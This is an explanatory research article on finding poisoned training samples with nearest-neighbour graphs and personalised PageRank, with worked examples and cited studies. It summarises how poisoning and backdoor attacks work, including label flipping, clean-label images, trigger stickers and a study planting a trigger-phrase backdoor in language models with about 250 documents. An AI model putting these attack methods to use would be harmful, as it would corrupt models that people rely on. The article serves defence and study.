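# Finding poisoned training samples with nearest-neighbour graphs and personalised PageRank

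## Poisoned data, representations and nearest-neighbour graphs

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model does something the attacker wants. The inserted or altered examples are called poisoned samples, and the rest are called clean.

One way to look for poisoned samples is to examine where each sample lies relative to the others. A neural network turns each training sample into a vector. The defender links each vector to its nearest neighbours to form a graph with one node per sample, then scores how unusual each node's position is. Some scores count edges or compare a sample's label with those of its neighbours. Others use a random walk, which moves from node to node along the edges. Personalised PageRank (PPR) is a random walk that repeatedly jumps back to a few samples that the defender already knows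 or believes to be clean or poisoned.

### What an attacker changes

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, a targeted attack makes it misclassify particular inputs, and a backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Anyone inspecting the training data also needs to know what the attacker did to the samples.

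The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes a sample's label but not the sample itself. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) trained a linear spam filter on 100 emails and flipped labels one at a time, each time choosing the email whose flip most increased the error on a separate validation set. After 20 flips, the filter's average error was 4.5 times its original level. This was a worst case, since the attacker knew both the training data and the learning algorithm.

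Clean-label poisoning works the other way round: the attacker alters the sample, and the label still looks correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. They took a photograph of a dog, *b*, and searched for a new image *x* that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

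where *t* is the fish photograph and *f* gives the vector that a pretrained network computes for an image. The first term pulls the new image towards the fish in the network's vector space. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog, so a human labeller still writes "dog". When the classifier learns to put this image on the dog side of its boundary, the nearby fish ends up there too. Over 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images, the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2% on average. The perfect record owes something to the set-up: the classifier had 2,048 trainable weights, more than it had training images, so it could fit whatever the attacker gave it.

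The standard example of a backdoor is a stop sign with a sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square to the training set of a traffic-sign detector and labelled them as speed limits. The trained detector then classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

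The stop-sign attack combines a trigger with wrong labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) point out in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that an attacker can instead add the trigger to samples that already belong to the target class. The labels are then correct, which makes the poison harder to spot, but the attacker has to corrupt a larger share of the data.

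The poisoned share of the training data can be tiny, at least for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

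In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their proportion, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. But if an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset is, those samples become harder to find as datasets grow.

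### Representations

A sample's representation is the vector that a trained network assigns to it, usually read from a late layer. In the dog-and-fish experiment, each representation had 2,048 entries. Late layers tend to respond to what a picture shows or what a text is about, so samples with similar content usually have representations close together.

A defender can get representations from the model trained on the suspect data, including the poison, or from an outside encoder, such as Sentence-BERT for text, that was trained earlier on other data. An outside encoder lets her screen the data before training the model. The choice also determines what kind of similarity the distances between samples measure.

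*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two groups overlapped in the raw pixels but separated along one direction in the representations of a network trained on the poisoned data, although the lengths of the vectors still overlapped a good deal. They separated because the trigger alone predicts the label, so the network learns to amplify it. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, which is consistent with this explanation.

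An outside encoder has not been trained on the poisoned data, so a small sticker should barely move a stop sign's vector. The picture would stay among the other stop signs despite its "speed limit" label. The same poisoned sample can therefore lie in a group of its own under the model trained on the poisoned data and in the middle of another class under the outside encoder.

For clean-label poisoning, the suspect model may be the worse source of vectors. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the vectors did not change and the poisoned image stayed next to its target. When they retrained the whole network, its early layers changed and the poisoned image moved back among the images that shared its label, where a defender using that network's vectors would find nothing odd about its position. So neither source of vectors is right for every attack, and a detector that does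 well with one may fail with the other for reasons unrelated to the graph.

### Building the graph

A kNN graph has one node per sample and an edge from each node to its k nearest neighbours. Building one requires choosing a distance, among other things. Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, are both common. If every vector has length one, both give the same neighbours, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). The contrast between near and far points weakens when there are many dimensions, so some methods first reduce the number of dimensions.

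If k, the number of nearest neighbours each sample is linked to, is too small, the graph splits into disconnected fragments, and if it is too large, edges connect unrelated samples. The effect of k also depends on the number of poisoned samples. Each sample in a poisoned group of m has only m − 1 possible neighbours within the group, so when k exceeds m − 1, at least k − (m − 1) of its edges must lead outside. For example, four near-identical samples may have only one another as neighbours when k is 3, but when k is 10, each has at least seven neighbours outside the group.

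The edges are initially directed, because sample A can have B among its nearest neighbours without B having A. A defender can keep the directions or make the graph undirected. A union graph joins two samples if either lists the other, while a mutual kNN graph joins them only if each lists the other. The mutual graph is sparser and more likely to leave a sample with no edges. It also limits each node to k edges, whereas a node in the union graph can have many more if many other samples list it.

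Edges can all have the same weight, or closer pairs can get larger weights, such as their cosine similarity. Weights matter most for random walks, which follow each edge with probability proportional to its weight.

Finally, the search for neighbours can be exact or approximate. Exact search compares every pair, which for a million samples means computing about 500 billion distances. Approximate methods find most of the true neighbours with much less computation. One of them, NN-Descent, improves rough neighbour lists by looking among the neighbours of neighbours. *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data* (Bratić, Houle and colleagues, 2018) reports that the computation it needs in practice grows roughly as n^1.14 for n samples, but that its results are good only when the data have few underlying dimensions. Errors matter for detection because a sample that the search wrongly leaves out of other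 samples' lists will look more isolated than it is.

### In-degree, components and hubs

A node's in-degree is the number of neighbour lists in which it appears. Every node sends out k edges, so the average in-degree is k however the data are distributed. A low in-degree suggests an outlier. Madsen's *KNN_IN*, the manual page for an outlier-detection function, states that the smaller the in-degree, the greater the outlierness.

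A connected component is a set of nodes that are all linked by paths, with no edge leading out of the set. Methods that spread scores along edges therefore cannot spread them from one component to another.

In-degree is harder to use with high-dimensional data. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that as the number of dimensions grows, a few points, called hubs, come to appear in a very large number of neighbour lists. One cause is that a point near the mean of the data is closer than most points to all the others, as *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains. Hubs leave fewer places in the lists for other points, and some points, called antihubs, appear in no list. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubs and antihubs in random Gaussian data and found that both became more pronounced as the dimension rose.

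A clean sample can have an in-degree of zero merely because its vector has many entries, and a defender who treats low in-degree as a sign of poison will flag it. Hubs cause a different problem. *scikit-hubness* (2019) notes that they can spread their information, such as class labels, too widely through the graph. If one of the samples from which suspicion spreads is a hub, many clean samples will receive some of it.

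Scaling the vectors to length one may reduce hubs a lot. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) simulates data with ten neighbours per point and measures the skewness of the in-degrees, which is zero when they spread evenly around the average. As the dimension increased, the skewness rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then 11.62 on Gaussian data, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 and then 0.37 when the same kind of data was scaled to length one. These results are a reason to check for hubs, but they don't guarantee that scaling removes them from real representations, which are not Gaussian.

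### Three assumptions about where poison sits

Every score needs some belief about what poisoned samples look like in the graph. Three are in use.

Isolation is the oldest of them and comes from general outlier detection. The idea is that poisoned samples are unlike ordinary data, so they have distant neighbours, few incoming edges, or no easy path from clean samples.

Poisoned samples share a trigger that clean samples lack. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes their representations becoming more aligned with one another as the model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's label. On this view, the representations of poisoned samples are unusually close together.

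Detection by label disagreement assumes that poisoned samples sit among samples with other labels, and it ignores how closely the samples are spaced. Paudice and colleagues used it to defend against label flipping. They find each training sample's k nearest neighbours and give the sample the most common label among them if that label's share reaches a set threshold of at least half. With 20% of labels flipped, this brought the spam filter's error back close to its clean level. With no attack, it made the filter slightly worse because it relabelled some genuine samples. Clean-label poisoning can also produce label disagreement. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates this with altered frog images that surround an airplane in the vector space, each correctly labelled "frog" but with airplanes for neighbours. The vote fails when enough poisoned samples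 are close together to outvote the clean ones, and Paudice and colleagues left coordinated attack points to later research.

The assumption that poisoned samples are isolated can contradict the assumption that they are grouped. For example, twelve samples could lie on a line, with seven clean ones at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, one sample at 11, and four more at 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3. With k set to 3, a simple score for each sample is the distance to its third-nearest neighbour. A defender who assumes isolation flags large scores, while one who assumes grouping flags small ones.

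| Sample | Distance to third neighbour | In-degree | Verdict under isolation | Verdict under grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 3 | 2 | 6 | ordinary | ordinary |
| Alone, at 11 | 7 | 0 | most suspicious | least suspicious |
| In the group, at 20.1 | 0.2 | 3 | least suspicious | most suspicious |

If the four samples near 20 are copies of one poisoned document, a defender who assumes that poisoned samples are isolated will clear all four and flag the stray at 11. In-degree doesn't distinguish the copies either, because they list one another as neighbours and so each has an in-degree of 3, which is the average.

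She could instead measure isolation by whether a random walk from clean samples can reach a sample. The walk never reaches the group, because no edge connects it to the rest of the graph. In the union graph, the walk does reach the stray at 11, which has three clean samples among its nearest neighbours. This measure reverses both of her conclusions, so a method needs to specify what a sample is isolated from.

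None of these numbers would change if an attacker had flipped the label of the sample at 3. It would still be a small hub, with close neighbours and the highest in-degree on the line, so it could only be found by comparing labels.

### Two baselines without a graph

The grouping assumption does not need a graph, and graph methods often have to compete with two older detectors that do without one.

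*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering. The method takes the last-hidden-layer vectors of all samples with the same label, compresses them and splits them into two clusters. It flags the smaller cluster as poison if that cluster is much smaller than the other, or if two clusters fit the vectors clearly better than one.

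Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most and scores each sample by its squared distance from the class mean along that direction. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned samples, deletes 1.5 times that many samples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model.

Both methods get weaker as poison gets rarer. Guo and colleagues observe that k-means, the algorithm behind the two clusters, works poorly when the clusters differ greatly in size, and that the spectral method needs an upper bound on the amount of poison, which a defender may not have. Tran and colleagues prove that the spectral method separates poisoned from clean samples if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poison and σ² bounds the variance in any direction. That threshold is 120σ²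 with 5% poison and 24,000σ² with 250 poisoned samples in a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to tighten the constant, so a smaller distance may be enough in practice. But a few samples add little to the overall variance of a large class, so the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to them.

Even plentiful poison can escape detection if it resembles the clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned by a method that hides the trigger during training. The experiment gave the detector the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images. For most class pairs, none of the flagged images was poisoned.

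### From a score to a decision

A score only ranks samples, so the defender needs a cut-off to decide which ones to flag. She can flag a fixed number of samples, as in the spectral method, or look for a gap in the scores. If she has samples she trusts, she can also set the cut-off so that only a chosen share of them would be flagged. The share of clean samples that a detector flags is its false positive rate (FPR).

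When poisoned samples are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at an FPR of 1%. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches all 250. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean samples, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 2.4% of the roughly 10,250 flags are right, so someone who checks them by hand reads about 41 samples for every poisoned one. For half the flags to be right, the FPR would have to drop to 0.025%.

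The same detector gives very different results on a typical image benchmark. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned, an FPR of 1% gives about 48 false alarms, and 84% of the flagged images are poisoned. The difference comes entirely from the number of clean samples relative to poisoned ones. Experiments in which 5% of a class is poisoned therefore provide limited evidence of how a detector would perform on a web-scale corpus, unless they report results at very low FPRs.

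How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged samples. If the defender deletes all 10,250, she loses about 1% of her data, which may not matter. The loss is more serious if the false alarms are mainly unusual but legitimate samples, which a detector that relies on isolation would tend to flag. Flags that are right only 2.4% of the time are useless as grounds for accusing whoever supplied the data.

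A filter that deletes samples may not need to catch every poisoned one. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to stop that attack. However, an attacker who expects the filter can add more poisoned documents.

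## Personalised PageRank on a kNN graph, step by step

Counting a sample's edges reflects only its immediate neighbours. A random walk can also reflect more distant samples, but on an undirected graph it does so only if it keeps jumping back to where it started. In PPR, the walk jumps back to the known clean or poisoned samples, called seeds.

### A walk without restarts

Write wᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between samples i and j, with wᵢⱼ = 0 if there is no edge, and W for the matrix of all these weights. The degree of sample i, written dᵢ, is the total weight of its edges, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From sample i, the walk moves to sample j with probability wᵢⱼ/dᵢ. These probabilities make up the transition matrix:

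P = D⁻¹W

A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities π that one more step of the walk leaves unchanged. On an undirected graph, each sample's stationary probability is its degree divided by V, the sum of all the degrees. To check this, set πᵢ = dᵢ/V and take one step:

Σᵢ πᵢPᵢⱼ = Σᵢ (dᵢ/V)(wᵢⱼ/dᵢ) = (1/V) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ = dⱼ/V = πⱼ

The sum Σᵢ wᵢⱼ equals dⱼ because the weights are symmetric. If the graph is connected, this is the only stationary distribution, and the walk's long-run visit frequencies match it wherever the walk starts. Running the walk for a million steps therefore gives a defender roughly the same information as adding up each node's edge weights.

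For example, a graph might contain four clean samples (1 to 4), all linked to each other, and three poisoned samples (5 to 7), also all linked to each other. One edge, between 4 and 5, connects the two groups, and every edge has weight 1. The degrees sum to 20, so the walk spends 0.15 of its time at each of samples 1, 2, 3 and 5, 0.20 at sample 4, and 0.10 at each of samples 6 and 7. Poisoned sample 5 therefore has the same score as three of the clean samples. Samples 6 and 7 have the lowest scores, but only because their group is smaller. If the attacker had inserted five samples, all linked to each other, most of them would have scored higher than most of the clean samples.

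Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, uses the same result to calculate the outcome of the walk without running it. He wanted to find samples with odd labels, such as unusual treatment decisions for hospital patients. For each possible label, he builds a graph of the samples that carry it, adds the sample under test, and uses that sample's share of the total edge weight to estimate how typical it would be of the label. A sample is suspicious if it fits the other label much better than its own.

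This score can be misleadingly high for samples far from all others. Suppose a sample's shares, after weighting for how common each label is, are 0.0001 under its own label and 0.0009 under the other. The other label then gets a probability of 90%, although the sample resembles neither group. To correct this, Valko adds a constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.01 would cut the 90% to about 8%.

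The derivation fails on a directed graph because wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ can differ, so a walk without seeds can add information. R-graph, a detector that needs no seeds, uses such a graph.

### Adding restarts

In PPR, the walk jumps back to a seed with probability α at each step and otherwise follows an edge as before. If s is the distribution from which it picks the seed, the scores p satisfy

p = αs + (1 − α)Pᵀp

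where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Solving for p gives the closed form

p = α(I − (1 − α)Pᵀ)⁻¹s = α Σₜ (1 − α)ᵗ(Pᵀ)ᵗs

with t running from 0 upwards and I the identity matrix. The sum is the easier version to interpret. (Pᵀ)ᵗs shows where a walk from the seeds is likely to be after t steps, and PPR averages these distributions with weights that shrink as t grows. The average number of steps between restarts is (1 − α)/α, or about 5.7 when α is 0.15. More than half of the weight then goes to walks of fewer than five steps.

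If the walk is equally likely to restart at each seed, the scores from several seeds are the average of the scores from each seed alone. A defender can therefore add or drop a seed without recomputing the scores for the others.

Papers define α differently, so a value can't be copied from one to another without checking. Some use α for the probability of following an edge, so their 0.85 is the same as 0.15 here. *Using PageRank to Locally Partition a Graph* (Andersen, Chung and Lang, 2006) uses a lazy walk, which stays where it is half of the time when it doesn't restart. The paper shows that a restart probability of α in the lazy walk gives the same scores as 2α/(1 + α) in the ordinary walk, so 0.15 in the ordinary walk corresponds to about 0.081 in the lazy one.

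### Computing the scores

Inverting a matrix with a million rows is impractical, so defenders would approximate p. Power iteration starts with p = s and repeatedly puts the current p into the right-hand side of the equation. With sample 6 as the only seed and α = 0.15, the first round leaves 0.15 at sample 6 and puts 0.425 at each of samples 5 and 7. After the second round, 0.12 has crossed the bridge to sample 4, and samples 1 to 3 still have nothing. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 0.85, so reducing it by a factor of a million takes about 85 rounds. In a graph with a million samples and an average degree of 20, those rounds take about 1.7 billion steps along edges.

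Andersen and colleagues' push algorithm avoids visiting most of the graph. It keeps two numbers for each sample, a settled score and a residual still to be distributed. At the start, all of the residual is at the seed. The algorithm picks any sample whose residual is at least ε times its degree, where ε is a tolerance the user sets, and adds a share α of that residual to the sample's settled score. In the lazy version, half of the rest stays at the sample as residual and its neighbours split the other half equally. In the ordinary version, the neighbours split all of the rest. The algorithm repeats this step until every sample's residual is below ε times its degree.

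The running time does not depend on the size of the graph. A push at a sample of degree d settles at least αεd of the total probability, which is 1, so the degrees of the pushed samples, counted once per push, sum to at most 1/(εα). The work in each push is proportional to the degree, so the total work is at most proportional to 1/(εα). The result never overestimates a score, and it underestimates a sample's score by at most ε times the sample's degree.

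Suppose 250 of the million samples are poisoned, and each has 20 edges, almost all to other poisoned samples. If the score spread evenly over this group, each sample would get about 0.0002 per edge, so a tolerance of 0.00001 would be small enough. The computation would then take at most about 1.2 million steps, less than a thousandth of what power iteration takes.

This saving matters when the defender looks for high scores near a poisoned seed. If she starts from clean seeds and looks for low scores, she needs accurate values in the part of the graph where push may leave zeros. A zero there can mean either that the walk cannot reach the sample or that the algorithm stopped before reaching it, so power iteration is safer with clean seeds.

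### Trusted seeds and poisoned seeds

A defender who has some trusted samples can restart the walk at those and flag the samples with the lowest scores. If she has instead found a few poisoned samples, she can restart at those and flag the samples with the highest scores. The trusted samples have to cover the whole range of clean data, but a single poisoned sample may be enough if the rest of the poison is close to it.

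Both ideas come from research on web spam. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), describes a way to separate reputable web pages from spam. Experts check a small set of pages, and trust spreads from the good ones along their links. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. Using an index of 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista, they report that fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web.

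"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" shows why PageRank is needed by starting with a simpler rule that fails, which is to trust every page within a fixed number of links of a known good page. In the paper's seven-page example, the rule trusts only good pages when the limit is one or two links. At three links, it also trusts a spam page that a single good page links to, so only four of the five trusted pages are good. The paper therefore reduces trust with each link and splits it among the links on a page. PPR does both, since the factor 1 − α reduces trust at each step and the division by degree in the transition matrix splits it.

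Anti-TrustRank is the counterpart of TrustRank for distrust. It starts from known spam pages and follows links backwards, on the assumption that pages linking to spam are probably spam too.

Spam pages often link to good ones, but in TrustRank these links don't raise the spam pages' trust, because trust flows only in the direction of the link. An undirected kNN graph loses this protection. If a poisoned sample has clean samples among its nearest neighbours, a union graph joins them with edges that also carry trust back to the poisoned sample. In a directed kNN graph, the poisoned sample would gain trust only if it were among the nearest neighbours of a sample that already had some. But a clean antihub, which is in no other sample's neighbour list, would get no trust unless it was a seed. A mutual graph removes one-sided edges but can also cut off clean samples with unusual content.

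A kNN graph also differs from the web in that no one chooses its edges. People who write good web pages have a reason not to link to spam, but kNN edges depend only on distances, so an attacker who can place a sample close to clean data can create edges to it from clean samples.

### The seven samples again

The table gives the scores for the seven-sample graph with α = 0.15, first with poisoned sample 6 as the seed and then with clean sample 1. The "per degree" columns show each score divided by the sample's degree.

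| Sample | Degree | Without restarts | Seed 6 | Seed 6, per degree | Seed 1 | Seed 1, per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 3 | 0.150 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.294 | 0.098 |
| 2 and 3 (clean), each | 3 | 0.150 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.177 | 0.059 |
| 4 (clean) | 4 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.028 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| 5 (poisoned) | 3 | 0.150 | 0.232 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 6 (poisoned) | 2 | 0.100 | 0.297 | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
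| 7 (poisoned) | 2 | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.037 | 0.018 |

Both seeds separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. All three poisoned samples score higher than every clean sample when the seed is sample 6, and lower when it is sample 1.

The raw scores still somewhat favour samples with high degree. With seed 6, sample 5 outranks sample 7, although 5 has an edge to a clean sample and 7 has edges only to poisoned ones. With seed 1, sample 4 outranks samples 2 and 3, although it is the only one of the three with an edge to a poisoned sample. Dividing each score by the sample's degree corrects both orderings. With seed 6, it also raises the ratio of the lowest poisoned score to the highest clean score from 1.7 to 2.7.

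If all edges have the same weight, dividing the PPR equation by degree shows that the divided score of any non-seed sample is (1 − α) times the average of its neighbours' divided scores. For sample 7, the neighbours have 0.077 and 0.149, which average 0.113, and 85% of that is 0.096. A sample is therefore suspicious to the extent that its neighbours are, with the suspicion reduced at each step away from the seed.

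This also shows where division can go wrong. A clean sample whose only edge leads to a poisoned sample gets 85% of that sample's divided score, because it has no clean neighbours to lower the average. Some samples in a mutual graph have only one edge, so a defender would need to treat flags on them with care.

Andersen and colleagues also divide the scores by degree, and they use the result to choose a cut-off. Their procedure, called a sweep, sorts the samples from the highest divided score to the lowest and considers the top one, the top two, and so on. It computes the conductance of each set, which is the number of edges leaving the set divided by the total degree of the samples inside or outside it, whichever is smaller, and selects the set with the lowest conductance. With seed 6, the conductance is 1 for sample 6 alone, 0.5 for samples 6 and 7, 0.14 for all three poisoned samples, and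 0.33 when sample 4 is added. The sweep therefore selects the three poisoned samples, and the size of the group doesn't have to be specified in advance.

The sweep doesn't use anything specific to poison, though. Near-identical clean images can also form a set with low conductance, and the sweep would return that set if the defender started from one of them.

### More edges between poison and clean data

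The example has only one bridge. The next table shows the effect of adding a second bridge, between samples 3 and 7, and then a third, between samples 2 and 6. The seed is still sample 6 and α is 0.15, as before.

| Bridges | Share of the score on clean samples | Lowest poisoned score | Highest clean score | Ratio | Ratio per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.192 | 0.113 | 1.70 | 2.74 |
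| 2 | 37% | 0.186 | 0.117 | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.138 | 0.147 | 0.94 | 1.25 |

With three bridges, clean sample 2 has a higher raw score than poisoned samples 5 and 7, so no cut-off on the raw scores separates the two groups. Dividing each score by the sample's degree still separates them, but the margin shrinks from a factor of 2.74 to 1.25.

Andersen and colleagues prove that if the seed is drawn from a group with probability proportional to its degree, the expected share of the score outside the group is, for the ordinary walk, at most the group's conductance times (1 − α)/α. This makes sense because (1 − α)/α is the average number of steps between restarts, and the conductance limits the chance of leaving at each step. There are seeds, together accounting for at least half of the group's total degree, for which the share outside the group is at most twice this bound.

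If 250 poisoned samples have 20 edges each, and 50 of those edges in total lead to clean samples, the conductance is 0.01 and the average leak is at most 5.7%. With 500 edges to clean samples, the bound rises to 57%. The bound can be loose. For the triangle with one bridge, it is 81%, but the true average is 32%. A seed at the border leaks more than one further inside, so starting from sample 5 instead of sample 6 raises the share on clean samples from 28% to 38%.

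In a large dataset, even a substantial leak may do little harm if it spreads over hundreds of thousands of clean samples. False alarms will tend to be the clean samples just across the bridges, because the leaked score reaches them first.

The theorem helps only if the poisoned samples form a group. PPR ignores labels, so a sample with a flipped label, or with a trigger that hardly affects an outside encoder's output, gets about the same score as its clean neighbours.

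### Wrong or missing seeds

Mistakes among the seeds matter more than mistakes elsewhere because every walk starts from a seed. Suppose the defender uses samples 6 and 1 as poisoned seeds, although sample 1 is clean. Averaging the two columns of raw scores ranks sample 1 highest, at 0.174, and poisoned sample 7 lowest, at 0.114. Dividing by degree partly corrects this. Samples 5, 6 and 7 then score higher than samples 2, 3 and 4, but sample 1 still outranks sample 5.

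This case is severe because one of the two seeds is wrong. If one seed in twenty were wrong, only 5% of the total score would start at that seed. But that score would concentrate around the seed, and its neighbours might still end up above the cut-off.

Correct seeds can also be unrepresentative. *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper on web spam, found that TrustRank is biased towards communities that contain many of its seeds. In training data, if nearly all the trusted samples are daylight photographs, night-time photographs will get low scores and the defender may flag them as poison. Including trusted samples from every class would help, though a class can contain several groups with few edges between them.

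Any sample in a connected component without seeds gets a score of zero, because a random walk cannot leave the component it starts in. A defender using clean seeds would therefore rank these samples as the most suspicious, while one using poisoned seeds would treat them all as clean, including any second group of poisoned samples that the defender doesn't know about.

A zero means the graph has no information about how the sample relates to the seeds. In early versions of their trust score, Gyöngyi and colleagues gave a neutral value of one half to pages with no path from a good seed. The PageRank version has no neutral value, so a defender using it should list unreached samples separately. She can then inspect some of them and use those as further seeds.

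### Choosing k and α

If k is at least the size of a poisoned group, every sample in the group must link to samples outside it. With ten poisoned samples and k = 20, the group's conductance in a union graph is at least 0.55, so a walk from a poisoned seed would soon leave the group. With k = 9, the ten samples could link only to each other. If no clean sample also had any of them as a nearest neighbour, a walk from clean seeds would never reach them and all ten would score zero.

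A small k therefore suits small groups of poisoned samples, but it also breaks the clean data into more pieces. The defender rarely knows how many samples are poisoned, so she could compute the scores for several values of k and see which samples stay suspicious.

The restart probability α controls how far the score spreads from the seeds. When α is close to 1, the walk rarely leaves the seeds, so poisoned samples a few edges away get almost no score. Lowering α spreads the score further, but as α approaches 0, the seeds lose their influence and each node's score becomes proportional to its degree.

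With α = 0.01 and sample 6 as the seed in the one-bridge graph, the walk averages 99 steps between restarts. Clean sample 4 then has the highest score, 0.191, while the poisoned seed scores 0.119, lower than any clean sample. Dividing each score by the sample's degree ranks the three poisoned samples first again. However, the lowest poisoned score is then only 1.13 times the highest clean score, down from 2.7 times at α = 0.15.

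Hubs make the same bias worse, because a hub in a union graph collects some score from every neighbour the walk visits. This alone may make a clean hub look suspicious when the seeds are poisoned, or a poisoned hub look clean when the seeds are trusted. Dividing by degree corrects for the number of edges, but it doesn't remove the paths that a hub creates between otherwise distant parts of the graph. A mutual graph limits these effects by capping each sample's edges at k.

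### What one edge can change

If the bridge between samples 4 and 5 disappears, the clean samples' share of the score from seed 6 falls from 28% to zero. On a real kNN graph, a slight change in one vector or an error in an approximate neighbour search can add or remove an edge like this.

Epasto, Mirrokni and colleagues (2022) studied this sensitivity in *Differentially Private Graph Learning via Sensitivity-Bounded Personalized PageRank* because they wanted to publish PPR scores for a social network without revealing whether any two people in it were connected. If one edge can change the scores a lot, the scores may reveal whether that edge exists.

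Suppose every node in an unweighted graph has at least D neighbours both before and after an edge is added or removed. For a version of the push algorithm, the total change in the scores, summed as absolute differences over all samples, is at most 2(1 − α)/(αD²) if the edge doesn't touch the seed and 2(1 − α)/(αD) if it does. Here α is the restart probability of the lazy walk, so a restart probability of 0.15 in the ordinary walk corresponds to α = 0.081.

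| Fewest neighbours, D | Bound, edge away from the seed | Bound, edge at the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The bound of 2.27 doesn't limit anything, because two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than 2 in total. Epasto and colleagues also give examples showing that the bound's dependence on D is about as good as it can be. Every sample in a union kNN graph has at least k neighbours, so k can replace D. This doesn't hold for a mutual graph, where some samples may have one edge or none. A single edge can therefore matter most in the mutual graph, even though that graph limits hubs best.

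These are worst cases for one edge, but a new training sample adds at least k edges to a union graph and can push other samples out of existing neighbour lists. The bounds therefore can't guarantee stable scores when an attacker inserts a sample, even if k is large.

Using several seeds is a simple precaution, since an edge at one seed then directly affects only part of the total score. Epasto and colleagues instead limit how much score the push algorithm may send along any one edge, which keeps the total change below a level the user chooses, for any graph. This makes the scores less accurate, especially around samples with few neighbours, where the limit blocks a larger share of the flow. The limit might also weaken a single edge linking poisoned and clean data, but their experiments concerned privacy, not poisoned samples.

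### The closest published test

No published study seems to have tested PPR on a kNN graph of training samples as a poison detector, though one could easily have been missed. SEEP, a detector that spreads suspicion from a few seeds, uses a similar idea. The evidence on PageRank and kNN graphs comes from work on exploring clean data.

In *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science*, Chau, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied PageRank to the directed kNN graphs that UMAP builds in order to plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They used two standard collections of 60,000 images each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). The edge weights adjusted for how densely packed each region is. The restart probability was 0.15, but the walk had no seeds and could restart at any image. They wanted to find images that represent the data well, so they focused mainly on high scores.

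The images with the highest scores looked typical of their classes, and those with the lowest scores looked atypical. This fits the isolation assumption, but the atypical images were ordinary members of the dataset, so a defender who flagged low scores would have wrongly flagged them.

The ranking depended little on k. Chau and colleagues tried six values from 5 to 100, and the rank correlation between pairs of rankings averaged about 0.95 and was never below 0.82. When they selected up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring images, 50 to 60% of the selection was the same for all six values. They did not report this overlap for the lowest-scoring images, which a defender would care about more. The correlation over 60,000 images could also stay high even if the ranks of a few dozen poisoned ones changed a lot.

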